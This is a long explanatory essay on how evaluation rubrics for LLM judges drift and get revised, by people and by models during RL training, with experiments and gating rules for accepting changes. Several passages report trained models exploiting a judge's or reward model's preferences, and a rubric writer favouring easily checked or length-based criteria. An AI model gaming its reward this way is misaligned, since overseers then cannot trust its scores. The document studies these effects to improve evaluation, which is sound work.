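*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a repeat of the EvalGen finding. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services each worked through three prompts. For each one, they wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three outputs. Both experts and lay users refined and added criteria after reading the outputs, so the drift was not limited to software developers or to EvalGen.

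Some of the added criteria seem to express views the dietitians already held but hadn't thought to write down. For example, one dietitian added a criterion excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended both for weight loss. Other additions copied what the outputs did. After one output opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product is an ideal choice. The dietitians also wrote an average of 4.2 criteria each about whether an answer was easy to understand, having written none before they read outputs.

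Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this revision is real criteria drift and how much is overfitting, where the criteria suit the particular outputs but won't carry over to others. They also found that the criteria of experts, lay users and models became more alike after they all read the same outputs. If two people read the same 50 answers and agree on a change, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the change than it seems. The researchers recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and return later to look for errors and omissions. They didn't test whether criteria written this way make a judge more accurate.

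Sometimes people can't fully judge an output just by reading it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their conversations with LLMs over two weeks and rated them again about 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after trying the advice, including a recipe. These revisions are good candidates for discovery, because the new information came from the result and not from the model's habits. The shop's equivalent is a parcel that a customer posts after getting a wrong answer and the shop sends back.

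Developers may also revise criteria to help them choose between models. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a project in which experts compared a judge's ratings with their own view of a chatbot's outputs and said whether the criteria captured anything meaningful, while developers looked for criteria that separated the models they were comparing. A criterion that every model passes doesn't help developers choose, but it may still express something the specification requires. In that case, dropping it makes the rubric better at ranking models but less faithful to the specification.

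Recent work still disagrees about when to write criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises tools that require criteria upfront and presents Attune, which derives criteria by looking at what outputs with the same score have in common. It assumes criteria drift and doesn't test it. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, recommends that the examiner write or review the rubric before grading starts and keep track of its versions. It also recommends separate paths for valid alternative answers, which reduces the need to change the rubric midway. Law examiners can plan for alternatives because they have an expected solution to work from, but the shop doesn't have one for questions that customers haven't asked yet.

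### Regrading after a change

Researchers who analyse interviews face a similar choice. They label passages with codes, which they can set in advance from a theory or draw from the transcripts. *Navigating transitions*, a study of nursing teams, began with four codes from an existing theory and allowed for themes that the theory didn't cover. *Attitudes among Parents towards Return of Disease-Related Polygenic Risk Scores* also set its codes in advance, then refined them using the first four interviews.

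When the codes change, earlier coding has to be revised too. *Experiences and practices of evolution instructors at Christian universities* drew its codes from the transcripts and revised them three times. It went back through the transcripts with the new codes after each of the first two revisions, and by the third, little needed to change.

Revising a rubric after reading outputs resembles the way researchers revise interview codes after reading transcripts, but a close fit means something different in each case. Interview codes describe what people said, so they should fit the transcripts closely. A rubric describes what outputs should be like, and if it fits the outputs closely, its criteria may have been loosened to accept their faults. A team can still regrade every output after a revision, as researchers recode every transcript, but it can't take a close fit as evidence that the rubric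 is right.

Teachers are closer to the shop's position, since they grade against a standard and still find answers they hadn't expected. Carleton College describes how MurphyKate Montee, who teaches calculus there, builds her rubric while grading exams. She uses Gradescope, a program that applies each rubric change to the work she has already graded, so exams graded early and late are scored by the same criteria.

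Regrading is harder when the change needs fresh judgement. Berkeley CDSS's *Exam Grading*, a guide for course staff, suggests sorting written answers into groups before awarding points. Graders put clearly right answers in one group, clearly wrong answers in another, and each remaining kind of response in its own group, which usually makes 4 to 10 groups. They then write a rubric that covers the groups. If they change their minds later, they regrade a few groups instead of every answer.

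If the shop skipped this step, its labels would reflect two different standards. Suppose the staff passed the fourth answer they read, which told a customer that a heated blanket is electronics and so has a 30-day return period. At the 31st answer, about earbuds, they decide that the documents must support such categories. If they don't regrade the blanket answer, they will have passed one answer and failed another for the same inference. A judge that applies the new wording perfectly will then disagree with the blanket answer's label.

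The opposite mistake is to keep applying the old standard just to stay consistent. One EvalGen participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to match their earlier grades. Changing the earlier grades would also have made the grading consistent, without the wrong labels.

### From a development sample to a frozen rubric

The shop can combine these practices by revising freely on a limited set of answers, called a development sample, and then stopping.

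1. Draft the rubric from the specification before reading any answers.
2. Read the development sample. Give each answer a pass or fail with a short reason, and group answers that raise the same question.
3. For each proposed change, record the answer that prompted it and the words of the specification that support it. Someone who doesn't know the failure rates then accepts it, refuses it or amends the specification.
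4. Regrade every answer that the change could affect, including those that passed.
5. Repeat until further reading produces no changes, then freeze the rubric and give it a version number.

Drafting the rubric before reading outputs matters because people without a rubric tend to grade outputs against each other. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), student graders said that a rubric made them grade more strictly and rely less on comparing responses. If most of the assistant's answers are mediocre, a grader who only compares them can mistake a slightly better one for an acceptable one.

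Practical guides differ on whether to write the rubric before or after judging outputs. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* has experts write a strict rubric first, label 30 to 50 samples, and revise the rubric where they disagree. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* starts with an expert's pass/fail verdicts and written critiques, on the grounds that having to decide and explain forces the expert to articulate expectations. A team can combine the two by drafting a rubric first and then writing a reason for each verdict. Teams that want the rubric to be learned from labels can have a model revise it.

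As for the size of the sample, hamel.dev suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. This finds common problems and misses rare ones. If a kind of failure occurs in a share *p* of outputs, a random sample of *n* outputs includes at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In a sample of 30 outputs, a failure that occurs in 5% of outputs has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs in 1% has only a 26% chance. Staff who know which questions are risky, such as those about returns of opened goods, can add more of them to the development sample.

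Once the rubric is frozen, the shop needs fresh answers to test it, because the staff have already fitted the wording to the development sample. Evans describes the same arrangement for very large trials, where researchers may use the first stage to choose an endpoint if they test it only on data collected afterwards. If the fresh answers reveal another gap, the staff can open a new version of the rubric, but the answers that prompted the change then join the development sample. The shop can compare pass rates from the two versions only on answers it has graded under both.

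## When a model rewrites the rubric from outputs during training

In the procedure suggested for the shop, the person who decides whether to change the rubric doesn't know how often outputs fail it. Some recent methods for training language models do nearly the opposite. During training, a model rewrites criteria because every output passes them or every output fails them.

The methods use reinforcement learning. The model in training writes answers, an LLM judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Under a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's score, or reward, with the rest of the group:

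advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Eight answers and three criteria

Suppose the shop trains its assistant by having it write eight answers to the question about the opened earbuds. Each answer's reward is the share of three criteria it meets.

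| | Answers 1 to 5 | Answers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| States the 30-day deadline correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Invents no steps or options | Yes | No |
| Mentions the rule on opened hygiene products | No | No |
| Reward | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Advantage | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Only the second criterion affects training. The first adds 1/3 to every reward and the third adds nothing, so neither changes how the answers compare. Deleting both would leave the advantages at +0.77 and −1.29. Once the assistant stops inventing steps, all eight answers will earn 2/3 and it will learn nothing more from this question, even though it still never mentions the rule that could cost the customer the postage. The shop's usual rule, which fails an answer for a single No, would make an even worse reward because all eight answers would score zero from the start.

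A criterion is saturated when every sampled answer meets it. While saturated, it provides no training signal. But if the assistant later starts getting deadlines wrong, for example, a saturated criterion requiring correct deadlines will again separate good answers from bad ones.

A criterion can also look saturated by chance. If the assistant meets a criterion 90% of the time, all eight answers will meet it in about 43% of groups (0.9^8). In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write video scripts and checked how group size affects this error. Measured against the scores for all eight scripts, the false saturation rate was 4.7% with a sample of six and 13.2% with a sample of four.

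### Adding, adjusting and replacing criteria

Adding criteria is one way to restore a difference between answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search for sources and write long research reports with citations. They first released the system in November 2025.

1. Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds. These stay in the rubric throughout training.
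2. At each step, the model in training writes several reports on the same question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, then proposes new criteria. Some reward a strength and others penalise a fault.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on the initial and added criteria, and the model learns from the scores.
5. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. If too many remain, it keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

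Rewriting the rubric from outputs can catch faults that nobody would think to rule out in advance. When the researchers trained the model on a single request for a survey paper, some of its answers contained Python code. The added criteria penalised irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained it as training went on. The criterion against irrelevant code is a discovery in the sense used for human revisers, because anyone who wanted a survey paper would accept it without knowing how many answers broke it.

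The fifth step is weak because the system keeps an added criterion if it separates the current reports, whether or not it matters much to the person who asked. If all eight of the shop's answers left out the hygiene rule, a new criterion about that rule would give them all the same score, and the system would delete it. An initial criterion about the rule would survive, but the assistant would learn nothing from it until at least one answer happened to mention the rule.

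*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes CoCA, a method that handles this case by loosening the criterion.

1. The model in training writes four answers from the question alone and four more with the rubric in view.
2. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. If all eight answers meet a criterion, DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites it to be stricter. If none do, it rewrites the criterion to accept partial progress. It may change only the wording, not the weight.
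4. The judge scores the same answers again on the rewritten criteria, and the model learns from the new rewards.

The four answers the model writes with the rubric show what it can do when told the criteria. If it meets a criterion only when it can see the rubric, CoCA keeps that criterion's wording and may train the model to give similar answers without the rubric.

In the shop's case, CoCA might loosen the third criterion to "mentions that the shop doesn't take back some products". An answer that said this would score higher than the others, and the assistant could work towards the actual rule from there.

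In a medical example from the paper, a user asks for screening and monitoring intervals under the latest guidelines. One criterion requires the response to ask where the clinician is, and none of the eight answers do. CoCA loosens the criterion to require only that the response acknowledge that practice differs by region. A response can meet the new criterion and still give the intervals for the wrong country. If a person had made this change permanently because the model kept failing, it would be an accommodation.

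Only 14% to 16% of the rewritten criteria achieved their purpose, which was to separate the answers written without the rubric. The effect on training was larger because one useful criterion is enough to make a group's rewards differ. Rewriting restored some difference in 42% to 45% of the groups in which every answer had earned the same reward.

RARE lets GPT-5.4 replace criteria on which all eight scripts get full marks, up to three at a time. Each new criterion is about a remaining difference between the scripts. If every script fails a criterion, RARE leaves it alone because the model being trained may not have learned to meet it yet. This is safer than loosening the criterion, but it doesn't help the model learn the missing behaviour.

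In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user had requested. GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion that checked for those elements with one about whether the ending explained the earlier clues. The new criterion separated the scripts well, but the old one was much closer to the user's request.

### What the gains were scored on

The clearest evidence that rewriting helps comes from an experiment by Tian and colleagues. They used a version of RARE in which all questions about one type of video share a six-criterion rubric. When a model revised that rubric for the first time, the researchers split training into two branches from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and random state. One branch kept the original rubric and the other used the revised one. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 points after 20, on a 100-point scale.

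Only the rubric differed between the branches, so the revision is the most likely cause of the gap. But the effect is small and comes from one revision for each of three types of video. The version that gives every question its own rubric gained more over a full training run, scoring 75.8 against 72.0 with fixed rubrics.

To test whether the evolving rubric had worked, GPT-5.4 scored all these scripts on twelve fixed metrics. GPT-5.4 had also written the revised criteria, so it may have favoured scripts that met them. A human comparison makes this less of a worry. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

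In DR Tulu, training with evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over training with the initial criteria alone. Those benchmarks use fixed criteria that people wrote or verified, so the gain from an evolving rubric was again measured with fixed ones.

CoCA beat training with a fixed rubric by 2.4 to 3.1 points, averaged over seven benchmarks for each of three small models. Some of this gain came from extra sampling, since CoCA used eight answers per question and the fixed-rubric method used four. When both used eight, CoCA's lead on three medical benchmarks was 1.4 points.

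The seven benchmarks also differ in who wrote their criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, where CoCA gained 3.9 to 5.0 points on a hard subset. A model wrote the criteria for a set of Chinese counselling conversations, and the gain on that set makes up 40% and 45% of the total gain for two of the three models. The counselling results show that CoCA's answers better satisfied another model's criteria, which is weaker evidence that the counselling itself improved.

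Rewriting is only one part of CoCA, which also trains the model on what it can do when it sees the rubric. Adding only the rewriting to fixed-rubric training helped most on HealthBench, the benchmark closest to the training questions, where the score rose from 41.9 to 46.3. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the score fell from 49.9 to 48.7.

Evolving rubrics also don't always beat fixed ones. Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts, and it scored 70.4, below the 72.0 for fixed rubrics. This is weak evidence about research reports, because they were comparing a rival method with their own, and scripts don't need the web searches that inform DR Tulu's criteria. But it does show that adding criteria that distinguish between the answers isn't enough to improve them.

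All three methods train on a changing rubric but measure progress with a fixed one. The two choices are consistent because a criterion that every answer meets is useless for training but can still be worth measuring.

The training reward can't replace the fixed measurement, because rewards from early and late in training may come from different criteria. Shao and colleagues also found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks. They suggest that a model may learn the preferences of the judge that trains it. The shop could use an evolving rubric for the reward, but it should still grade the finished assistant with its frozen one.

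### Whether a rewritten criterion keeps its meaning

A higher benchmark score doesn't show that the rewritten criteria were faithful to the specification. The model may improve despite some bad criteria, and the benchmark may not cover their errors. Comparing the old and new wording is more informative.

Zhang and colleagues checked CoCA's rewrites by sampling 200 from each of three training datasets and asking another model, Qwen3.7-max, whether each one kept the original's target and still rewarded or penalised the same behaviour. It judged that 98.4% did so for HealthBench, 95.1% for the counselling conversations and 94.1% for ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. These figures are based on a model's judgements, and the researchers say that human inspection could make the rewriting more reliable.

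Even if all these judgements are right, the audit tests something weaker than faithfulness. A loosened criterion is meant to pass answers that the original would fail, so it can keep the same target and still produce different verdicts. For example, the answer "We don't take back some products, but you can return your earbuds" meets the loosened criterion about products the shop doesn't take back. It would fail the original because it never mentions the hygiene rule, and the customer may mail back earbuds that the shop won't accept.

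Tightening has the opposite risk, that correct work will fail. Under CoCA's prompt, a tightened criterion requires clearer, more complete or more specific evidence of the same behaviour, which a good answer may not need. The surplus requirements in the security-report experiment show how easily this can fail correct work.

Small losses of meaning could also build up if each rewrite started from the previous one. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 95% chance of keeping the original intent, and later rewrites never restore lost meaning. After ten rewrites, a criterion would have only about a 60% chance of keeping its original intent. That chance would be 54% if each rewrite had a 94% chance, and 82% if each had a 98% chance. An audit that looks only at single rewrites could therefore find few problems even when about four in ten criteria had lost their original intent.

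This doesn't happen in CoCA, because its rewrites don't accumulate. Each time training returns to a question, the rewrite starts from the original rubric, and the new wording affects only the current update. Longer training alone should therefore not reduce the share of rewrites that keep the rubric's intent. The specification's owners also still have the original text, so they can grade the finished model against it.

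Starting again takes extra time because the system has to keep rewriting and rescoring criteria. In the HealthBench experiment, 500 steps would take an estimated 51 hours with CoCA, compared with 25 with a fixed rubric. But CoCA reached the fixed-rubric model's final score in half as many steps, so it got there slightly sooner.

RARE's replacements accumulate because the system stores the new criteria and uses them the next time it reaches the question. In the video experiments, training went through the questions only twice, which limits how much a rubric could change. But Tian and colleagues also trained a model on 500 writing prompts, taking 32 at a time for 200 steps, or about 13 visits per prompt. The system could replace up to three of the five criteria on each visit, so in principle it could have replaced all the original ones.

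CoCA's audit wouldn't work for RARE, because a replacement criterion in RARE isn't meant to keep the intent of the old one. The auditor would have to check whether the new criterion follows from the user's request and whether the rubric still covers what the old criterion tested.

To test whether the model still met the dropped criteria, Tian and colleagues had it write eight new scripts for each of 939 requests whose rubrics had changed. After the first pass through the training data, all eight scripts fully met the dropped criteria in 56.0% of cases. By the end of training, this had risen to 66.3%, so in about a third of cases at least one script still fell short of a criterion that no longer counted towards its reward.

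The model may still have been able to meet the dropped criteria. At the end of training, 90.4% of individual scripts still fully met them, and some criteria may have looked saturated only by chance. The final scores on 2D animation are also reassuring, with RARE's scripts getting 100 out of 100 for covering the user's requirements, compared with 97.5 under fixed rubrics. The researchers know that scripts in these experiments still mostly met the old requirements only because they kept the dropped criteria and tested them again.

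### Training the model that writes the rubric

A system can also train the model that writes the rubrics. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to write rubrics for grading the answers. The model sees only the question when it writes a rubric, but its reward depends on how the rubric separates two answers. A small judge scores both answers with the rubric, and the reward increases with the supposedly better answer's lead over the other.

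The method picks the better answer without human judgment. One version picks the current model's answer over one from at least 20 training steps earlier, on the assumption that the model has improved. If its answers had only become longer, a criterion that favoured length would also earn a reward.

As training went on, the model increasingly wrote the expected answers into its criteria. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the model before this training wrote five equally weighted criteria about using the right formulas, finding the maximum and explaining why the best rectangle is a square. The trained version put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144. Across 100 test questions, the share of criteria containing specific values, such as numbers or formulas, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

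Criteria with specific values suit a weak judge, because checking an answer for 144 is much easier than checking a mathematical argument. In this example 144 is correct, but the rubric writer works out the expected answers itself. If it gets one wrong, a judge that follows the rubric perfectly will reward the mistake and penalise the right answer. The researchers used text patterns to count criteria with specific values, so their count doesn't show whether the values are right.

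The weights also moved towards criteria the judge could check easily. For a request to summarise how AI affects software development, the untrained model gave half the weight to relevance, depth, accuracy and flow, while the trained model gave 80% to formatting and keywords and 20% to content. The user had specified the format and keywords, so those criteria belong in the rubric, but nothing in the request makes them four times as important as the content.

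The model that learned from these rubrics averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a model that learned from the untrained writer's rubrics. Most of the benchmarks, such as school mathematics and programming, have answer keys or tests, so measuring this gain mostly doesn't depend on a rubric. The gain also doesn't show whether the rubrics were faithful on open-ended questions.

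Li and colleagues tested this more directly by checking whether the trained writer's rubrics ranked pairs of research answers in the same order as rubrics written by human experts. The two sets of rubrics agreed on 58.4% of pairs from HealthBench and 59.3% from ResearchQA, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The untrained writer's rubrics agreed with the experts' on 53.0% and 57.2%. Training improved agreement, but it remained low. Some of the disagreement may come from the judge, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and the rubric writer had never trained on research tasks.

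Other results also suggest that a rubric's value in training is a poor guide to its accuracy. On a standard test, a conventional reward model, which scores each answer without written criteria, picked the better answer 86.4% of the time, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics. Yet the model trained with that reward model averaged only 59.7% on the twelve benchmarks. Li and colleagues think the trained model learned to exploit the reward model's fixed preferences.

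### Revising against a written procedure

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a model can make a rubric more faithful by reading outputs. The paper studies AI agents that have to choose and follow written procedures, such as a company's steps for preparing a report. The rubric tests whether an agent chose the right procedure, followed its steps in order and checked the result. Unlike a request for a video script, the procedures set out much of what the rubric should contain.

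One model writes the first rubric from the task and the procedures, and another uses it to score records of what agents did. A third model reads some of the records and proposes a small change to the rubric, such as requiring evidence that the agent ran a script. The third model can't delete a critical step or approve its own change. The system tests the change on records the third model hasn't seen, and accepts it only if the rubric improves on them without introducing errors such as giving credit for steps an agent only claimed to have taken.

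The researchers compared the first and final rubrics on 50 test cases for which people had set out the right procedures, steps and checks.

| | First rubric | Final rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human key points that the rubric covers | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Requirements with no support in the task | 2% | 0% |
| Agreement with the human reference on whether to accept an agent's work | 82% | 96% |

Rewriting therefore added missing requirements without adding unsupported ones. This result comes much closer to testing faithfulness than a benchmark score does, because the rubrics were compared with what people said they should contain. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each rubric covered each key point in the human-written reference, and it may have given credit for wording that a person would find too vague.

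Zhu and colleagues used the rubrics to choose training examples, not as a live reward, so the model in training had no chance to exploit them. They kept an example only if the agent scored at least 95% on the rubric and passed a separate test of the finished work. Two small models trained on examples chosen with the first rubrics completed 16% and 28% of the test tasks. When the examples were chosen with the final rubrics, the models completed 24% and 32%.

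## Reviewing a rubric with a model, and deciding which changes to accept

Teams often run self-review in a loop because it needs no human labels and looks careful. Asgari and colleagues tested it on rubrics that already worked. They showed the reviewing model no outputs, so it couldn't loosen a check because outputs kept failing it. Self-review still changed the standard in the rubric text, usually for the worse.

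### What self-review did to two working rubrics

The experiment used 108 reports on the 12 synthetic cloud environments, 36 of them correct and 72 flawed. Twelve of the flawed reports omitted a real weakness that the rubric authors hadn't known about. There were two starting rubrics, one that the researcher had written by hand and a label-taught one that a model had drafted and then revised once after seeing 36 labelled reports.

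A model then reviewed each rubric four times. The researchers gave it a description of each environment and the current checks, but no reports, labels or verdicts. They prompted it to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. In some runs they also limited what the model could change.

| Reviewing model | Hand-written rubric: correct passed (97% at the start) | Label-taught rubric: unforeseen omissions caught (100% at the start) |
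|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, first run | 6% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, second run | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, keeping the number of checks fixed | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging checks | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict because the models added requirements that weren't part of the task. Across all 12 environments, it began with one check that required advice on fixing a weakness, and after four rounds of free revision it had 11 to 13 such checks. In the payroll environment, Opus's final version also required reports to mention missing logs on a second account and at least one minor gap, such as missing resource locks. None of the three correct reports did any of this, so all three failed.

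The label-taught rubric became too lenient about omissions. In nearly every environment, Opus deleted the open check for other real weaknesses, in one case calling it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced the open check with a list of expected items, so it no longer caught anything not on the list. Haiku kept the open check but, in several environments, wrote the expected answer into it.

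Opus had a plausible reason for the deletion in the payroll environment. The check gave credential and key weaknesses as examples of what to look for, but the description Opus saw contained none, so the examples looked like a mistake. However, the judge graded some reports against a longer description, which included an account with old access keys. A model that reads only the rubric can't tell whether a check has no purpose or is there to catch a rare flaw.

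The omission figures come from only 12 reports, so 8% is one report, but the fall from 100% is still far too large to be due to chance.

### The same drift on human-labelled data

On RAGTruth, human labels had raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%. That share fell to 46.4% after one round of self-review and was 48.2% after a second, so about four fifths of the gain was lost. The judge did catch somewhat more hallucinations than before (94.6%, up from 89.3%).

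The change notes show why. In the labelled responses, annotators had overlooked small errors in minor details, such as a slightly miscounted streak, so the model had written an exemption for them. During self-review, it removed the exemption on the grounds that misquoted numbers or dates in minor details "are still unfaithful". That standard is reasonable, but it is stricter than the one the annotators had applied.

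On SummEdits, the set of conversation summaries, the judge passed 78.4% of consistent summaries before self-review and 58.8% after two rounds of it. When the model could only delete and merge checks, the share fell less, to 70.6%. The merged checks may have caused this smaller drop, because they were longer and each required more, but the drop amounts to four summaries out of 51, so it could also be chance.

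### Why the model's own tests found nothing

Before these experiments, Asgari and colleagues had tried to repair a model-written rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. They had the model write 72 test reports and label each one as a pass or a fail. A judge graded the tests with the rubric, and the model revised the rubric wherever a grade differed from its label. In every round, the grades matched the labels on 71 or 72 of the 72 tests. After three rounds, the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports.

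The loop failed because the model wrote its "good" reports to its own standard, including the remediation advice its checks required. The tests could have exposed a badly worded check, but not a wrong requirement that appeared in both the tests and the rubric.

The researchers then gave the model the ordinary self-review prompt plus 36 reports from four environments, each labelled pass or fail with no explanation. For each report, the model also saw the judge's verdict and its answer to every check. One payroll report, for example, was labelled "pass" but had failed the checks on extra logs, resource locks and remediation.

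A single revision based on these labels raised the share of correct reports that passed to between 81% and 83%, and the rubric still caught every flaw it had caught before. The model inferred that remediation was optional and applied this to all 12 environments. In the eight environments for which the model was given no labels, the revised rubric passed 75% of correct reports.

### Seeing outputs and having an outside standard

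This suggests that a model can write good checks once it has evidence of the standard, but can't recover the standard by rereading its own rubric. Seeing outputs seems to matter less, though the security experiment doesn't prove this, because the successful revision gave the model reports, labels and the judge's answers together.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) comes closer to separating outputs from labels. Five judges from three companies applied each part of a rubric to a set of outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the parts on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed outputs and the judges' reasons but no human labels.

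On news summaries from SummEval, the judges' agreement with each other rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting the same number of other parts, chosen at random, hardly changed this agreement. The judges' rank correlation with human experts did not improve, however: it was 0.50 before and 0.49 after. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chat, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

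The shop could get the same result if five judges split over whether calling earbuds electronics is a light inference, and an editor settled it by writing that product categories always count as light inferences. The judges would then all pass the earbuds answer, but they could all be wrong. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear wording, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what that wording should mean.

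The best counterexample is the method in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which improved rubrics without human labels. A model drafted the rubrics, added missing criteria and removed bad ones. The researchers then ranked responses from eight models with the generated rubrics and with rubrics written by experts. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.36 to 0.41 after one round of refinement, and to 0.43 after a second.

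Rubricon uses some outside evidence. It compares responses from a model known to be strong with those from a much weaker one, and drops any criterion that the weak model passes clearly more often. On two of the four benchmarks, the model also received reasoning or example answers written by experts. But most of the first-round gain came before any criteria were dropped, when the model wrote test responses and a separate call checked them for faults. This process is quite similar to the loop that failed on the security reports.

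The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference. Rubricon ranks responses by the weighted share of criteria they meet, so adding an unnecessary requirement that no response meets leaves the ranking unchanged. Under the shop's pass/fail rule, the same requirement would make every answer fail, so the security results are the better guide for the shop. Tkachenko and colleagues themselves recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

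The self-review results also call for caution because all the judges, rubric writers and reviewing models in the study were Claude models, and other models may add different requirements or fewer of them. The reviewing models were also prompted for flaws that no check would catch, which encouraged additions. When Han and Kim had Opus rewrite whole rubrics once and told it not to add anything new, agreement with humans changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets.

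The self-review prompts for RAGTruth and SummEdits also left out the sentence defining when a claim counts as supported. The experiments therefore tested how a model reviews a rubric without the full specification. A model that could compare each check with the specification might do better, though the original RAGTruth checks were too strict even with that sentence in the prompt.

Evidence from other model families suggests that human labels can help models improve a rubric, but not always. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) had GPT, Gemini and Qwen models revise essay rubrics after seeing where their scores differed from human ones. They used 100 scored essays for the revisions and another 100 to decide which revisions to keep. On new essays, agreement with human scores improved for four of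 five models on one dataset, but for only two of five on the other.

### Credit and blame for each check

To decide whether to accept a model's changes, a team needs to know what each check contributes. When the judge answers No to *k* checks on an output, Asgari and colleagues give each of those checks a share of 1/*k*, so that a flawed output that fails three checks isn't counted three times. The share counts as credit if the output is flawed and as blame if it is correct. If a flawed output fails only one check, it is a unique catch for that check, because the output would pass without it.

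The equal split is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. If we add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when we add the first of the *k* failing checks, and each of the *k* is equally likely to be first. This formula applies only when a single No fails the output.

The paper works through an example with four checks and five outputs.

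| Output | Label | Checks answered No | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | A gets 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B get 1/2 credit each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D get 1/3 credit each |
| 4 | Correct | D | D gets 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

Adding up the shares gives each check a total.

| Check | Credit | Blame | Unique catches | Effect of deleting only this check |
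|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 0 | 1 | Flawed output 1 passes |
| B | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | No verdict changes |
| C | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | No verdict changes |
| D | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | Correct output 4 passes |

The credits add up to three, the number of flawed outputs caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of correct outputs failed. The team should keep A and can improve the rubric by deleting D.

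Deleting B or C alone would change no verdict, but deleting both would leave D as the only check that catches output 3. If the team then deleted D, no check would catch output 3, so it has to recalculate the figures after each deletion.

A check that gets no credit may still be essential. If none of the shop's labelled answers is about opened hygiene goods, a check for the hygiene rule will get no credit, however much the rule matters to customers.

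By these measures, the models chose badly what to delete in self-review. In the 12 runs on security reports, they deleted 186 checks. Most of these had caught flaws, including 78 with a unique catch, and only 2 carried any blame for failing a correct report.

The label-taught rubric had 23 checks that came from the labelled reports, and these accounted for 13 of its 24 unique catches. The rubric wrongly failed six correct reports, but only because of checks left over from the model's first draft.

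### Four gates for a proposed revision

Asgari and colleagues then tested four rules, which they call gates, for accepting or refusing changes. They applied each gate to the changes from the ten runs in which the model could do more than delete and merge. They used four environments as the labelled sample for the regression test and measured the resulting rubrics on the other eight.

| Gate | Rule | What it protects | Where it failed |
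|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Accept the whole revision only if correct passed and flawed caught each drop by fewer than two labelled reports, and no unforeseen omission is lost | Anything that shows up in the labelled reports | Accepted a Sonnet revision that cut correct passed elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Provenance freeze | Block automated edits to checks that came from people or labels, and block new checks that fail more than half of all reports | Existing checks, including those for rare flaws | Let in Haiku's new checks, which cut correct passed from 95.8% to 83.3% |
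| Credit-based gate | Block deletions that lose a unique catch, additions with any blame, and rewrites that do either kind of harm | Correct outputs, and catches that the labels show | Allowed deletion of the open check, so the rubric caught only 25% to 50% of unforeseen omissions |
| Combined gate | Apply the provenance freeze and the credit-based gate together | Both correct outputs and checks for rare flaws | Let correct passed fall from 75.0% to 58.3% in one Sonnet run |

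The regression test failed because Sonnet's revision didn't change any verdicts in the four labelled environments. It also failed on SummEdits, but for a different reason. There it accepted a revision that cut the share of consistent summaries passed from 78.4% to 58.8% on new items, because only one fewer passed in the labelled sample. The rubric had been developed using those labelled summaries, so they were poor evidence of how it would work on others.

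The provenance freeze needs no labels when the model proposes a revision, so it takes little effort to run. But its limit of one half can still allow a harmful new check that fails only a minority of reports. The freeze also keeps any mistakes already in the protected checks.

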